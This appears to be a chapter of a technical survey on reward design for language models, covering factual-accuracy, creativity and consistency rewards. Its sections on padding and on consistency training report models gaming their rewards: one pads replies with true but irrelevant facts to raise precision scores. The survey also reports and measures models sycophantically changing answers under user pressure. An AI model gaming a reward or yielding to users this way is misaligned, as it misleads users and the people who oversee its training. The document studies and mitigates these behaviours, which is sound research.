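The detail weight also affects how sure a model should be before adding a claim. For the 50-claim reply, one more claim raises the expected first term only if it has more than a 78% chance of being correct. With a detail weight of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 70%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that sets this threshold directly. Each correct claim adds 1 and every claim, correct or not, subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$, so adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct exceeds $\epsilon$. With a penalty of 0.7, the thin reply scores 1.2 and the full one 5. With a penalty of 0.9, they score 0.4 and −5.

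### True statements beside the point

Meta's team started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it on its own most precise replies, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's reply over the starting model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
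|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (detail weight 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (detail weight 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it padded its replies with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. General facts are easier to get right than facts about a little-known person, so such padding raises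 precision as well as detail.

The relevance bonus, with a weight of 0.1, largely stopped the padding, but it returned when the detail weight was also 0.1. With these weights, going from 29 correct claims to 44 adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as winning four more comparisons in ten. A model can therefore increase its reward by adding facts that make its replies noticeably less useful. Meta's main model leaves out the detail term, although the team also considers the version with all three terms and the lighter detail weight reasonable.

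The relevance bonus depends on which of two replies a language model prefers overall, so it can reintroduce approval into the reward. Scoring each claim on whether it helps to answer the question would reduce this risk.

Amatya and colleagues could not confirm the size of Meta's gains. In their reproduction, precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts, and the number of correct claims fell. They used about a tenth of Meta's training steps and trained only a small set of added parameters, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. More usefully, they found that about 36% of the biographies from their version of Meta's method were padded with true but irrelevant claims, and that the reward tended to be higher for biographies with more of them. Other models that wrote long replies padded at least as often, so the reward may not have caused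 the padding, but it did not discourage it.

When all five methods used the same starting model and tests, none substantially improved factual accuracy. This is a reason to doubt published gains measured on their authors' own benchmarks, though the training runs were again small.

### Rewarding the points that matter

*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures factual recall as well as precision, because a reply can make only correct claims and still omit important ones. Factual recall is how many of the relevant facts in a set of retrieved documents the reply covers.

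The distinction matters for sycophancy. In the hiking leaflet example, a model could offer several true facts about storms and leave the myth about lightning uncorrected, and every claim would still pass the check. Checking the response against a list of required points that included the correction would reveal the omission.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a reward. Language models write a rubric for each prompt, listing required and optional points. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points in the reply, plus up to 0.2 for optional points if all the required ones are there. With five required and four optional points, a reply that misses one required point scores 0.64, however many optional points it includes. A reply with all five required points and one optional point scores 0.85.

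The researchers combined coverage with a support score, which is 0 if any sentence in the reply is unsupported or contradicted and 1 otherwise. Their preferred reward is 0.5 times support, plus 0.4 times coverage, plus 0.1 for beating a reference reply. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Fully supported replies | Coverage | Claims per reply | Creative-writing wins |
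|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported replies, but the replies covered less of what the user needed. The all-or-nothing score makes this worse by favoring short replies. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, a 10-sentence reply passes 60% of the time and a 30-sentence reply only 21%. The same training halved the model's wins in creative writing, although the reward had nothing to do with creative writing. Other strict accuracy scores are likely to have similar side effects.

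The combined reward improved on the starting model in every column of the table. The gain in support was modest, and nearly three-quarters of replies still contained at least one unsupported sentence. With a second model, the combined reward raised the share of fully supported replies from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 0.364 to 0.461. Wang and colleagues also tested their own adaptation of Meta's reward (third row), which did better on support and worse on coverage than the combined reward. This isn't a fair test of Meta's original reward because the adaptation used the all-or-nothing support score instead of Meta's precision.

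In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) built the list of points from the model's own knowledge. They had the starting model answer each prompt eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that passed. Training then rewarded the model for including these facts and for getting them right. A separate truthfulness model estimated whether each claim in the reply was true.

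The balance between the truthfulness and checklist rewards mattered more than either reward alone. On one benchmark, the starting model had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. Training only on the checklist left precision at 0.42. Training only on truthfulness raised precision to 0.72 but cut recall to 0.37. Weighting the two equally raised precision to 0.55 and recall slightly, to 0.68. The method can therefore improve precision without losing detail, at least when a model starts out expressing its knowledge badly, but it can't teach the model new facts.

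### What claim checking costs

VeriScore, the claim checker that Meta used, originally took about two minutes per reply, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checking used 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs in addition to the 40 that trained the policy and generated replies. Human checking costs an estimated $4 per reply. Meta's run had about 4,000 prompts with four replies each, so checking them all by hand would have cost roughly $64,000.

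Most of the work in scoring accuracy is searching and reading. The Baidu team found that VeriScore used about 33 searches per reply and had language models read about 334,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Their own reward needed no searches during training and only about 1,500 tokens. It took 2 seconds instead of 11. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but both can be reused for many training runs. A policy may learn to exploit the truthfulness model, which judges claims without looking anything up.

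When several rewards depend on claims, a simpler way to reduce computation is to extract the claims from each reply once and reuse them. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes using the same list of claims to score both factuality and relevance.

### Where the checker goes wrong

Claim checkers are right much more often when they accept a claim than when they reject one. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. At those rates, a reply with six accepted claims and four rejected ones would score 60%, even though about 72% of its claims would be supported. The two people agreed on only 78% of the claims, so even careful human labels are uncertain.

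Many wrong rejections probably come from failed searches, because a true claim with no evidence in the search results gets the same mark as a false one. Training on these marks discourages claims that are true but hard to find online, and favours familiar, well-documented ones. Marking unverified claims as neutral, as Li and Ng do for sentences in the reasoning, would reduce this penalty, but it would also let a model invent details that nobody can check.

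The choice of evidence can affect accuracy scores more than the training method does. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Extracting claims is also unreliable, since two runs on the same replies produced identical lists less than half the time.

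A search can also return pages that repeat a popular misconception, which the checker might then accept. An audit should therefore include prompts in which the user states a false belief, and people should review the claims the checker accepted as well as those it rejected.

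## Scoring creativity

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, a definition that owes much to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A designer can't check a reply against every idea anyone has had, but can compare it with what the model usually writes for the same prompt.

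Unlike accuracy, creativity also depends on how a system's replies compare with one another. If a chatbot gave a thousand users the same brilliant metaphor, the metaphor would hardly be new by the thousandth time. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges a whole system as well as single replies. A creative system reliably produces replies that are good, depart from what the model usually writes and differ from one another. A reward that scores each reply on its own can't detect a lack of variety, so the designer has to compare several replies to the same prompt.

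### How preference training narrows the range of replies

KL-penalised training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a slight preference among good replies can make the output nearly uniform. Suppose a starting model uses five metaphors for time equally often, and the reward model scores "time is a river" 0.3 above the other four. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the river over any one of the others only 57% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained policy uses the river in 83% of its replies. Each of the other metaphors falls from 20% to about 4%, although raters liked them almost as much.

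Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, measured this narrowing in two Llama models. They trained the models with GRPO against an ordinary reward model, using 10,000 prompts from real users, and then tested the models on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts that are each normally answered ten times. A classifier counts how many replies differ enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another.

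For the 8-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct replies fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, so individual replies improved but became less varied. The 70-billion-parameter model started with less variety and fell from 2.95 to 2.31 distinct replies. Even before this training, it answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet.

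### The Artificial Hivemind

Different companies' models also give similar replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

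When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and success. The researchers did not test whether preference training causes the similarity between models. Shared training data, or training on text that other models wrote, could also explain it.

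These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of replies score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different prompts on unrelated topics. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs of replies that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt, with 20 to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, pairs of replies to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

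Neither study has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it often too. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

They tried to increase variety by rewording the prompt. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A diversity score built from embeddings can therefore rise because the wording has become more varied, even if the ideas have hardly changed.

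### Creative Preference Optimization

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) tried to reward all the parts of creativity at once. They started with pairs of human-written answers, one rated more creative than the other, and gave each higher-rated answer four scores.

| Score | How the researchers calculated it | What can score highly by mistake |
|---|---|---|
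| Diversity | Average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt | An answer that is off the topic |
| Novelty | Difference between the spread in meaning of the answer's own words and the spread in the other preferred answers | An answer with an unusually narrow vocabulary |
| Surprise | How improbable another language model finds the answer | Garbled text or an invented fact |
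| Quality | Score from a public reward model | A pleasing but ordinary answer |

Distance in meaning is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The novelty score uses the absolute difference from the usual distance, so words closer together than usual count as much as words further apart. The score can therefore favour a narrow vocabulary.

After rescaling each score to between 0 and 1, the researchers used their weighted sum to scale the DPO loss on each pair:

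$$-\,(\lambda_d D + \lambda_n N + \lambda_s S + \lambda_q Q)\;\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. $D$, $N$, $S$ and $Q$ are the preferred answer's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and the designer chooses the weights $\lambda$. The part after the brackets is the ordinary DPO loss. The scores change only how hard training pushes the model towards the preferred answer, not which answer is preferred.

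Suppose all four weights are 1. A winner with creativity scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 and a quality score of 0.6 gives its pair a total of 3.0. A more conventional winner with creativity scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the same quality score gives 1.2, so for the same DPO loss the first pair counts 2.5 times as much. Without the quality term, the totals would be 2.4 and 0.6, and the first pair would count four times as much. Adding a quality score can dilute the emphasis on creativity even when both answers are equally good.

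### The ratings and the results

The training data came from MuCE, a new collection of 245,030 human answers to psychological tests of creativity, such as finding an unusual use for a rope or inventing a hypothesis to explain an observation. At least two people rated each answer for creativity, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to drop raters whose ratings carried little information. About 43% of the data had never been public, so language models are unlikely to have seen most of it. These ratings are better evidence of creativity than thumbs-up data, because the raters were judging creativity and had not asked for the answers themselves.

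For training, Ismayilzada and colleagues used only English answers whose raters agreed fully, which gave 42,058 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with different combinations of the four scores.

- Models trained with only the diversity, novelty or surprise score did best on the measure they were trained for, with little loss of quality.
- Adding the quality score to any of these raised quality and lowered the targeted measure.
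- Three commercial chatbots, including GPT-4o, had high quality but low diversity, novelty and surprise.
- Plain DPO on the same pairs already outperformed those chatbots, so much of the gain came from the human ratings.
- For most of the scores, a weight of 0.5 gave the largest improvement, and higher weights added little or made results slightly worse.

When asked to complete a sentence about a sleepover, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all wrote about forts made from pillows or blankets. The model trained for diversity, novelty and surprise wrote about a rollercoaster made of air mattresses. The model trained only for surprise wrote about the guests operating on each other to implant an adrenaline gland.

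The automatic results are partly circular, since the researchers used the same formulas for diversity, novelty and surprise in training and testing. They also asked 15 people to compare sentence endings. The model trained on diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four baselines, and the model trained on those scores plus quality did slightly worse. But the 320 comparisons were spread across 20 pairings of models, or only about 16 per pairing. The researchers had also selected each model's best endings using their automatic scores.

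### Approval returns through the quality score

Creative Preference Optimization takes its quality score from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B, a reward model trained on preferences, so the score can reintroduce user approval into a reward meant to counterbalance it.

The effect is limited here because human creativity ratings determine which answer wins, and the quality score affects only how much the pair counts. It would matter more in GRPO, where the same score would directly determine which replies training reinforces. Setting the quality weight to zero removes the problem in this method, and the version without the quality score did better in the human comparison. Other methods can't drop the quality score, because they would then have nothing to distinguish an original reply from a random one. They need a judge with narrower instructions, such as to mark whether a story is coherent and follows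 the prompt.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li and colleagues also take the quality score from a preference reward model, but they multiply it by a diversity score. Their method, DARLING, samples eight replies to each prompt and uses a classifier to group those that say essentially the same thing. A reply's diversity score is the share of the other replies that differ from it. In their example, two of four jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug." Each scores 2/3 for diversity, because two of the other three jokes differ from it. The remaining two each score 1.

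Gibberish also differs from every other reply, so it gets full marks for diversity. Suppose the model writes eight jokes, of which six use the same pun, one is fresh and one is gibberish:

| Reply | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six similar puns | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Fresh joke | 0.7 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding the two scores ranks the gibberish slightly above a decent but common pun, whereas multiplying them gives it zero. The researchers' stated reason for multiplying is that the scores have different scales, so one can dominate the other in a sum.

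Multiplying quality by diversity works only if the quality score can't go below zero. Ordinary reward models often give negative scores. A reply with a quality score of −2 would get −2 if its diversity were 1 but −0.58 if its diversity were 0.29, so common bad replies would score higher than unusual ones. Albalak and colleagues avoid this by passing the reward model's score through a logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

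On NoveltyBench, DARLING produced 5.49 distinct replies with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly more than before training and far more than the 2.08 from ordinary GRPO. Its length-adjusted win rate was also higher, at 55.2% compared with 48.7%. With the larger model, it raised distinct replies from 2.95 to 4.26. The comparison with GRPO isn't fully controlled, because DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation.

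The wallet example shows a drawback that these numbers don't measure. The user asked for one shop and no explanation. After DARLING training, the model named three different shops in four tries, but each answer added a long justification, with details about warranties and photographs. The answers were more varied but followed the instruction less well, and they contained many more claims that could be false.

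### CreativeInstruct

Two methods from 2026 avoid rewarding the chatbot for particular creative replies. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses no creativity reward. It starts from the observation that a pretrained base model writes more varied text than the chatbot built from it, though the base model follows instructions less well.

The researchers create training examples by having the two models write together. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible, while the chatbot supplies the more predictable words and the punctuation. The researchers put tags around the base model's passages and fine-tune the chatbot on 12,000 of these tagged texts. The chatbot learns to insert the tags itself and to write more freely between them, so it no longer needs the base model.

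They also tested a Llama model trained with Creative Preference Optimization, which provides an outside check on that method. The table compares stories written by three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For difference in plot, GPT-5 mini estimated how much one story's characters and events would have to change to match another's. It also scored relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. A separate reward model scored writing quality from 1 to 10.

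| Measure | Original chatbot | Creative Preference Optimization | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning | 0.309 | 0.350 | 0.458 |
| Difference in plot | 0.366 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.39 |
| Writing quality | 5.93 | 6.09 | 6.65 |

Both methods made the stories more varied but less relevant. Creative Preference Optimization caused the larger drop in relevance, nearly one point on a five-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, in the paper that introduced the method, that quality barely suffered. Quality there was measured with a reward model trained on creativity ratings, so the measure may have given little weight to whether a reply followed the prompt.

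Human annotators judged CreativeInstruct's stories more creative than the original chatbot's in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. The benefit was much smaller for the newest and largest model, Qwen3 32B. Its score for difference in plot rose only from 0.466 to 0.478, while its writing quality fell from 7.39 to 6.32.

### Creative Priming

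Albalak and colleagues argue that directly rewarding creative replies is self-defeating, because training makes the rewarded replies more common and so less new. Their method, Creative Priming, leaves the chatbot unchanged and trains a second model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each prompt. When a user asked for a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer was to describe a single object that shouldn't exist there, and the chatbot wrote about an obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands in its cracks.

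During training, the priming model writes eight primers for each prompt, and the chatbot writes eight replies using each primer. Each primer's reward is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, including the replies' quality, their distance from the chatbot's usual replies, their distance from one another, and a language model's rating of the primer itself. GRPO then updates only the priming model.

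The researchers compared methods by generating 64 replies to each NoveltyBench prompt and counting the distinct ones. They counted first among all 64, then only among replies that a language model judged good and that were unlike the original model's. Diversified GRPO multiplies quality by embedding distance. All three trained methods in the table also rewarded replies that differed from the original model's.

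| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct replies | Distinct replies that were also good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | n/a |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Diversified GRPO produced more distinct replies than DARLING, but fewer than half as many that were also good and unusual. Counting distinct replies without checking quality would have wrongly ranked Diversified GRPO higher. Creative Priming did best on both measures, but lowered quality by about 5 points.

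Creative Priming has an advantage in this test because each of its 64 replies starts from a different primer, while the other trained models get the same prompt every time. The untrained primer has the same advantage and reached only 4.5, so training matters a great deal. More training data of the usual kind did not close the gap. Diversified GRPO improved when it sampled 32 replies per prompt instead of 8, but it still trailed Creative Priming on every combined measure, and it got worse with 64.

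The priming model also works with chatbots it never trained with. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average number of distinct replies out of 64 from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality from 90.2 to 94.3. If a designer already rewards the chatbot for accuracy and consistency, keeping creativity in a separate model prevents it from competing with those scores in training. But this requires generating two texts for every reply, and a primer can't give the chatbot knowledge or skills it lacks.

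### Whether the judges can recognise creativity

All these methods depend on an automatic judge of quality, and the evidence for such judges in creative writing is weak. *Beyond Correctness* tested them on matched pairs of texts. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and at least two of three had to agree on which was better. Ordinary reward models chose the same text as the annotators in only 52.7% of pairs on average. The table gives this percentage for each judge.

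| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models, range of four | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

One of the ordinary reward models, a version of the Skywork model that Creative Preference Optimization uses to score quality, scored 51.2% in Chinese. Its English results are best ignored because they are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

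The three RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before they choose. The best of them reached 81.8%, but only in English, and the average across all three models and both languages was about 65%, so reasoning alone is not enough for a high score. General chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason first, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others. The best reward model's training may matter more than the fact that it reasons.

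One ordinary reward model agreed with the annotators on 18.2% of pairs in Chinese poetry, its lowest rate for any genre, and 61.5% in Chinese role-playing, its highest. The poetry percentages suggest that there were only about 11 poetry pairs, so the extremes may be partly noise. The preferred texts also varied much more in length than the rejected ones, so a judge might have scored better by using length, despite the matching.

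Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating among replies of similar quality. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because removing the best and worst replies lowers a correlation even if the reward model is equally accurate on all replies. But GRPO often has to compare replies of similar quality, and small errors in those comparisons can steer training towards one style.

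Judges appear more accurate on ordinary samples. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score texts on the number, variety, unusualness and detail of the connections they made between ideas. The model's scores for stories correlated at 0.78 with human creativity ratings. But an ordinary sample can include dull or incoherent stories that are easy to mark down, so a high correlation doesn't show that the judge can tell which of two competent stories is more creative.

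People don't always agree either. In the human evaluation of CreativeInstruct, annotators agreed well about which set of stories was more creative, but agreed less than chance would predict about quality. Before training on a creativity score, a designer should collect matched pairs in the genres the product handles, have several people judge them, and check how well the people agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with them.

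### What creativity training does to accuracy

Few experiments have measured how rewarding creativity affects factual accuracy. The main tests of Creative Preference Optimization, DARLING, CreativeInstruct and Creative Priming cover writing, variety and, in two cases, mathematics, but not whether the trained models make more false statements.

Singh and colleagues are among the few researchers to measure correctness directly. Training on their creativity score improved storytelling by 10 to 13% in three models. Performance on programming tests, which check whether the code works, improved by 7 to 8% in two of them and fell by 1.5% in the third. They also saw the models occasionally lose factual grounding, mostly in code-related replies, but did not report how often.

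Variety seems to help in mathematics. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models with DARLING, giving correct answers a quality score of 1 and wrong ones 0, so a wrong answer earned nothing however original it was. The models solved more competition problems on the first attempt than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Sahu and colleagues found that CreativeInstruct was also a better starting point for mathematical training than the ordinary chatbot. On problems from American mathematics competitions, the training raised CreativeInstruct's accuracy from 42.8% to 47.8% and the chatbot's from 43.2% to 43.8%. These gains probably come from trying more approaches to a problem, which doesn't help a model recall facts such as someone's date of birth.

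Research on the inside of models suggests that rewarding creativity could weaken factual recall. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models that contributed most to creative story writing. They replaced each part's output with its average value, which removed its response to the prompt. For several of these parts, the models then answered more factual questions correctly, and the gains were well above those from changing 200 randomly chosen parts. Pushing the models' internal activity towards creative writing lowered factual accuracy.

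That is causal evidence of a link, but it comes from editing finished models, and training might improve creativity without the same trade-off. The link may not apply to every kind of creativity. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested the reverse effect and found that methods for reducing hallucination could either raise or lower divergent creativity, the ability to produce many different ideas. The methods had little effect on convergent creativity, the ability to find one good solution. These mixed results are consistent with the decline in creative writing that Wang, Yang and colleagues saw after rewarding only factual support.

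The choice of creativity measure probably affects the risk. A score that rewards improbable text can favor invented facts, because the truth is often more predictable. In the hiking leaflet example, a claim that lightning avoids people in red jackets would be more surprising than a correct warning. A designer can limit this danger by applying the creativity score only to prompts that ask for invention, and by giving no creativity credit to replies that present false claims as fact, which still leaves room for invented details in fiction.

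## Scoring consistency

A consistency score compares a model's replies to two or more related prompts. Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate it, and it can reveal sycophancy that no single reply would show. For example, a chatbot's praise for a business plan may look reasonable until someone sees that the chatbot criticised the plan for a user who disliked it.

### Three tests on pairs of prompts

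Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency directly, and give such tests a general form. For prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, the score is

$$\phi = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the prompts are related but the replies don't match as they should} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer decides which prompts count as related and what their replies must have in common. The invented examples below apply the score to three things that people call consistency.

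| What should not change the answer | First prompt | Second prompt | Scores 0 | Scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Is a lone tree a safe shelter in a thunderstorm? | A storm has started. Should I wait under that lone tree? | No to both | No, then yes |
| The user's belief | Can lightning strike the same place twice? | I'm sure lightning never strikes the same place twice. Can it? | Yes to both | Yes, then no |
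| Earlier turns of a conversation | How long should I wait after the last thunder? | Later in the same conversation: can I set off after ten minutes? | "30 minutes", then no | "30 minutes", then yes |

In the conversation test, the two replies only have to be compatible, so the judge must recognize that, for example, waiting 30 minutes contradicts leaving after ten minutes. The user must not add new evidence between the two questions, because that could justify a different answer. Reporting the three scores separately is best, because a model can give the same answer however a question is worded and still change it to match the user's opinion.

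Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can give conflicting answers to the same prompt. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the user believes. Two independent replies then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the user's belief instead lowers correct answers to 50%, the replies differ 50% of the time, but only 18 percentage points of that come from the belief.

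Rewarding agreement between replies also has the side effect of making the model more likely to give whichever answer it already gives most often. If the model gives one of two answers with probability $p$, the expected score for a pair is $-2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time can therefore raise its score by giving the wrong answer more often.

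*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a method that compares how often a model gives an answer instead of comparing single replies. It rewards the model for giving a user's suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it, so a model that is unsure can stay unsure.

### Training a model to ignore a user's hint

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned the test of users' beliefs into a training method called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The researchers started with multiple-choice questions, which they call clean prompts, and made a wrapped version of each by adding a hint, such as the user saying they like a particular wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the model to give the wrapped prompt the same reply it had given the clean one.

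They also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations as it reads the wrapped prompt to match those as it reads the clean one. The matching covers the text that follows the hint and appears in both prompts. For comparison, they used DPO with the clean reply as the winner and the model's reply to the wrapped prompt as the loser.

The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question from MMLU, a large set of exam questions not in the training data.

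| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both consistency methods raised scores by about 10 to 15 points on the four Gemma models. On Gemini, which initially resisted hints best, BCT raised the score by 3 points, and ACT's gain could be due to chance. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably worse. Accuracy on the same questions without hints stayed within about 3 points of its starting level for all three methods.

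The model supplies its own target replies, so they are never out of date. When Irpan and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy without hints fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. But if the model's own reply without the hint is wrong, training teaches it to be wrong with the hint as well.

### When a model should change its answer

A model that always said muscle turns into fat, however anyone asked, would pass all three consistency tests. A model can also pass by ignoring everything users tell it, even when they are right.

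Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, looked for this second problem. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. They took questions the models got wrong on their own and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for right hints as for wrong ones.

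Whether this is a fault depends on the product. A bare hint contains no argument, so ignoring one in an exam is defensible. But a user who says the model number starts with a B may be reading it off the machine. Tests with only wrong hints, like those in the table above, can't detect when a model ignores a correct one.

All the training hints came before the question, and the training was also usually much less effective when a hint came after the answer options. With hints of similar initial strength, ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when the hint came before the options, but by only 17% when it came after them. Gupta and colleagues tried making BCT's target replies depend on whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the overall effect. They point to another team's approach as more promising, which uses hints that are right half the time and rewards correct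 answers whether the hint is right or wrong.

Evidence should move a model much more than a hint does. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two separately. The model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether it is sure. If it is wrong, it receives a reference note supporting the right answer. This gives two rates:

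$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{answers right at first}}, \qquad \text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Across four question sets, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3 8B abandoned only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure and still respond to evidence.

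Training often failed to make models resist pressure while still updating on evidence. Ma and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking set, the rate of yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but the rate of updating on evidence fell by 53.7. Training on pressure and evidence together worked better, though it still failed to improve both rates in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models which adopt more of users' wrong claims also make more use of helpful new information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models.

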